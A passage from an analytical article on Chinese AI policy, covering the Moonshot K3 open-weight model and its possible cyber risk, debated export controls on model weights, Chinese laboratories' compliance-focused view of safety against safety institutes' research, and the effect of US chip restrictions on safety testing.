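Shakeel Hashim, who writes Transformer, thought the alarm in Washington was excessive. He inferred that K3 probably lacked the dangerous hacking abilities of the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because Moonshot admitted that K3 was not at the frontier. His inference is reasonable but uncertain, since a model can be behind overall and still be good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, but its analysis did not include K3.

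Hashim expected Chinese models to become dangerous within about six months. He thought Chinese companies would then stop publishing their best weights, because criminals could use them against China as easily as against anyone else. Schaefer adds that frontier models are expensive to train, so companies will be increasingly tempted to keep them closed and charge for them. But she also thinks popular open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Loke expects a compromise, with testing and disclosure for powerful open models instead of a general ban.

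Heads of Chinese laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who attended the conference, that the government was not pressing them to close their models. They said Alibaba had kept some models closed for commercial reasons. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the laboratories had not been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models.

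Trivium China reported on 25 July that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about the controls, so at least some of the industry had probably been told. The executives Graylin met may not have been among those consulted. Even a narrow restriction could have a large effect. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so a rule against exporting a particular model would amount to a rule against publishing it.

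Hashim's forecast had partly come true by the autumn. Alibaba was keeping its most powerful model closed, but Zhipu was still publishing weights. Neither choice shows that Xi's warning had an effect.

### Compliance in the laboratories, research in the institutes

After visiting Shanghai, Graylin wrote in a report with colleagues that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. They follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that safety in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

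He also found that the laboratories shared a definition of AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work". It was one of several long-term goals for them, and they did not think of it as a conscious or godlike machine. DeepSeek regarded multimodal ability as a precondition for AGI, as Jiang Daxin of StepFun had in 2024.

This definition helps explain why company leaders can talk about AGI without talking about catastrophe. The AGI Musk described was smarter than all humans, which immediately raised the question of who would control it. A system that does human work sounds more like a very good employee, so the danger is less obvious. The danger remains, though, because human work includes AI research, and a company with such a system could run thousands of copies of it to develop the next one.

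Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who contributed to the same report and had also attended in 2025, was more impressed. He calls Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and thinks foreigners should now take China's safety researchers seriously. One leading safety researcher told him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". At the conference, he saw research institutes, standards bodies and major developers taking part together in technical workshops and policy discussions.

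Triolo describes the work as divided between Shanghai and Beijing. Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai builds systems for testing advanced models. Tsinghua researchers in Beijing work on international evaluation standards and on ways to judge how mature a developer's safety practices are. Zeng Yi's group studies which risks to test for, including autonomous agents and existential risks, and has produced a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench. Triolo concludes that China no longer debates whether advanced AI needs dedicated safety institutions, only how to divide the work among them.

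Graylin and Triolo were largely describing different people: Graylin's finding is about what companies and regulators prioritize, while Triolo's is about what specialists outside the companies can do. The two findings can both be true, since a country can have skilled safety researchers whose advice its companies seldom seek. Graylin notes that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions, and Triolo accepts that China still has to turn its network into a trusted, independent evaluator.

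Triolo and Graylin differ more over how quickly the official idea of safety is changing. Triolo sees *anquan* beginning to include loss of control and national security risks such as cyberattacks, whereas Graylin found regulators still focused on content. Sixth Tone's reporting partly supports Triolo. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that he had heard more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and the site found that attention was moving from harmful text to autonomous agents. However, it described the companies as mainly concerned with making AI cheaper to run and putting it to practical use.

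The two accounts would really conflict if the institutes' findings began to change what companies release. There was little public sign of this in July. DeepSeek made an early connection of this kind that autumn, when it commissioned an outside assessment of loss of control. Graylin was describing what he heard in the summer, so the assessment does not refute him, but it suggests that loss of control can move onto a company's agenda quickly.

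### Chips and safety testing

Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe. They argued that if the US government cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because a laboratory without enough is more likely to cut corners. Testing an agent properly means running it many times on long tasks, which takes chips that are also needed for training and for paying customers. Adapting models to Chinese chips, which Graylin and colleagues report are roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, also takes engineers' time, some of which could otherwise go into safety.

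More computing power also makes models more capable, which weakens the argument. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power and uses 2 for safety tests. If its supply doubles and the split stays the same, the tests get 4 units, but everything else gets 196 instead of 98. The laboratory can then build a stronger model that needs more testing. Safety improves relative to capability only if the laboratory gives testing a larger share, which is unlikely without a new rule, given Graylin's own finding that laboratories treat safety as compliance.

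Supporters also say the restrictions are meant to slow China down. Hashim wants the United States to enforce its controls better, extend its lead, and eventually reach an agreement with China. He thinks Moonshot almost certainly trained K3 on American chips, and Triolo reports an allegation that the company used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. If Moonshot could get enough chips to train K3, it could presumably get some to test it.

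The laboratories could answer that a lead is useful only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. Graylin thinks the controls do hurt China, but that tightening them further would achieve less and less because Chinese companies have adapted. He also thinks they damage trust between the two countries, which would have to cooperate on any shared tests.

The complaint about computing power is more convincing from outside evaluators. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, had to rely on outside services to run DeepSeek's models in its 2025 tests. Supervised access to more computing power would help such evaluators test models without giving developers the means to train stronger ones.
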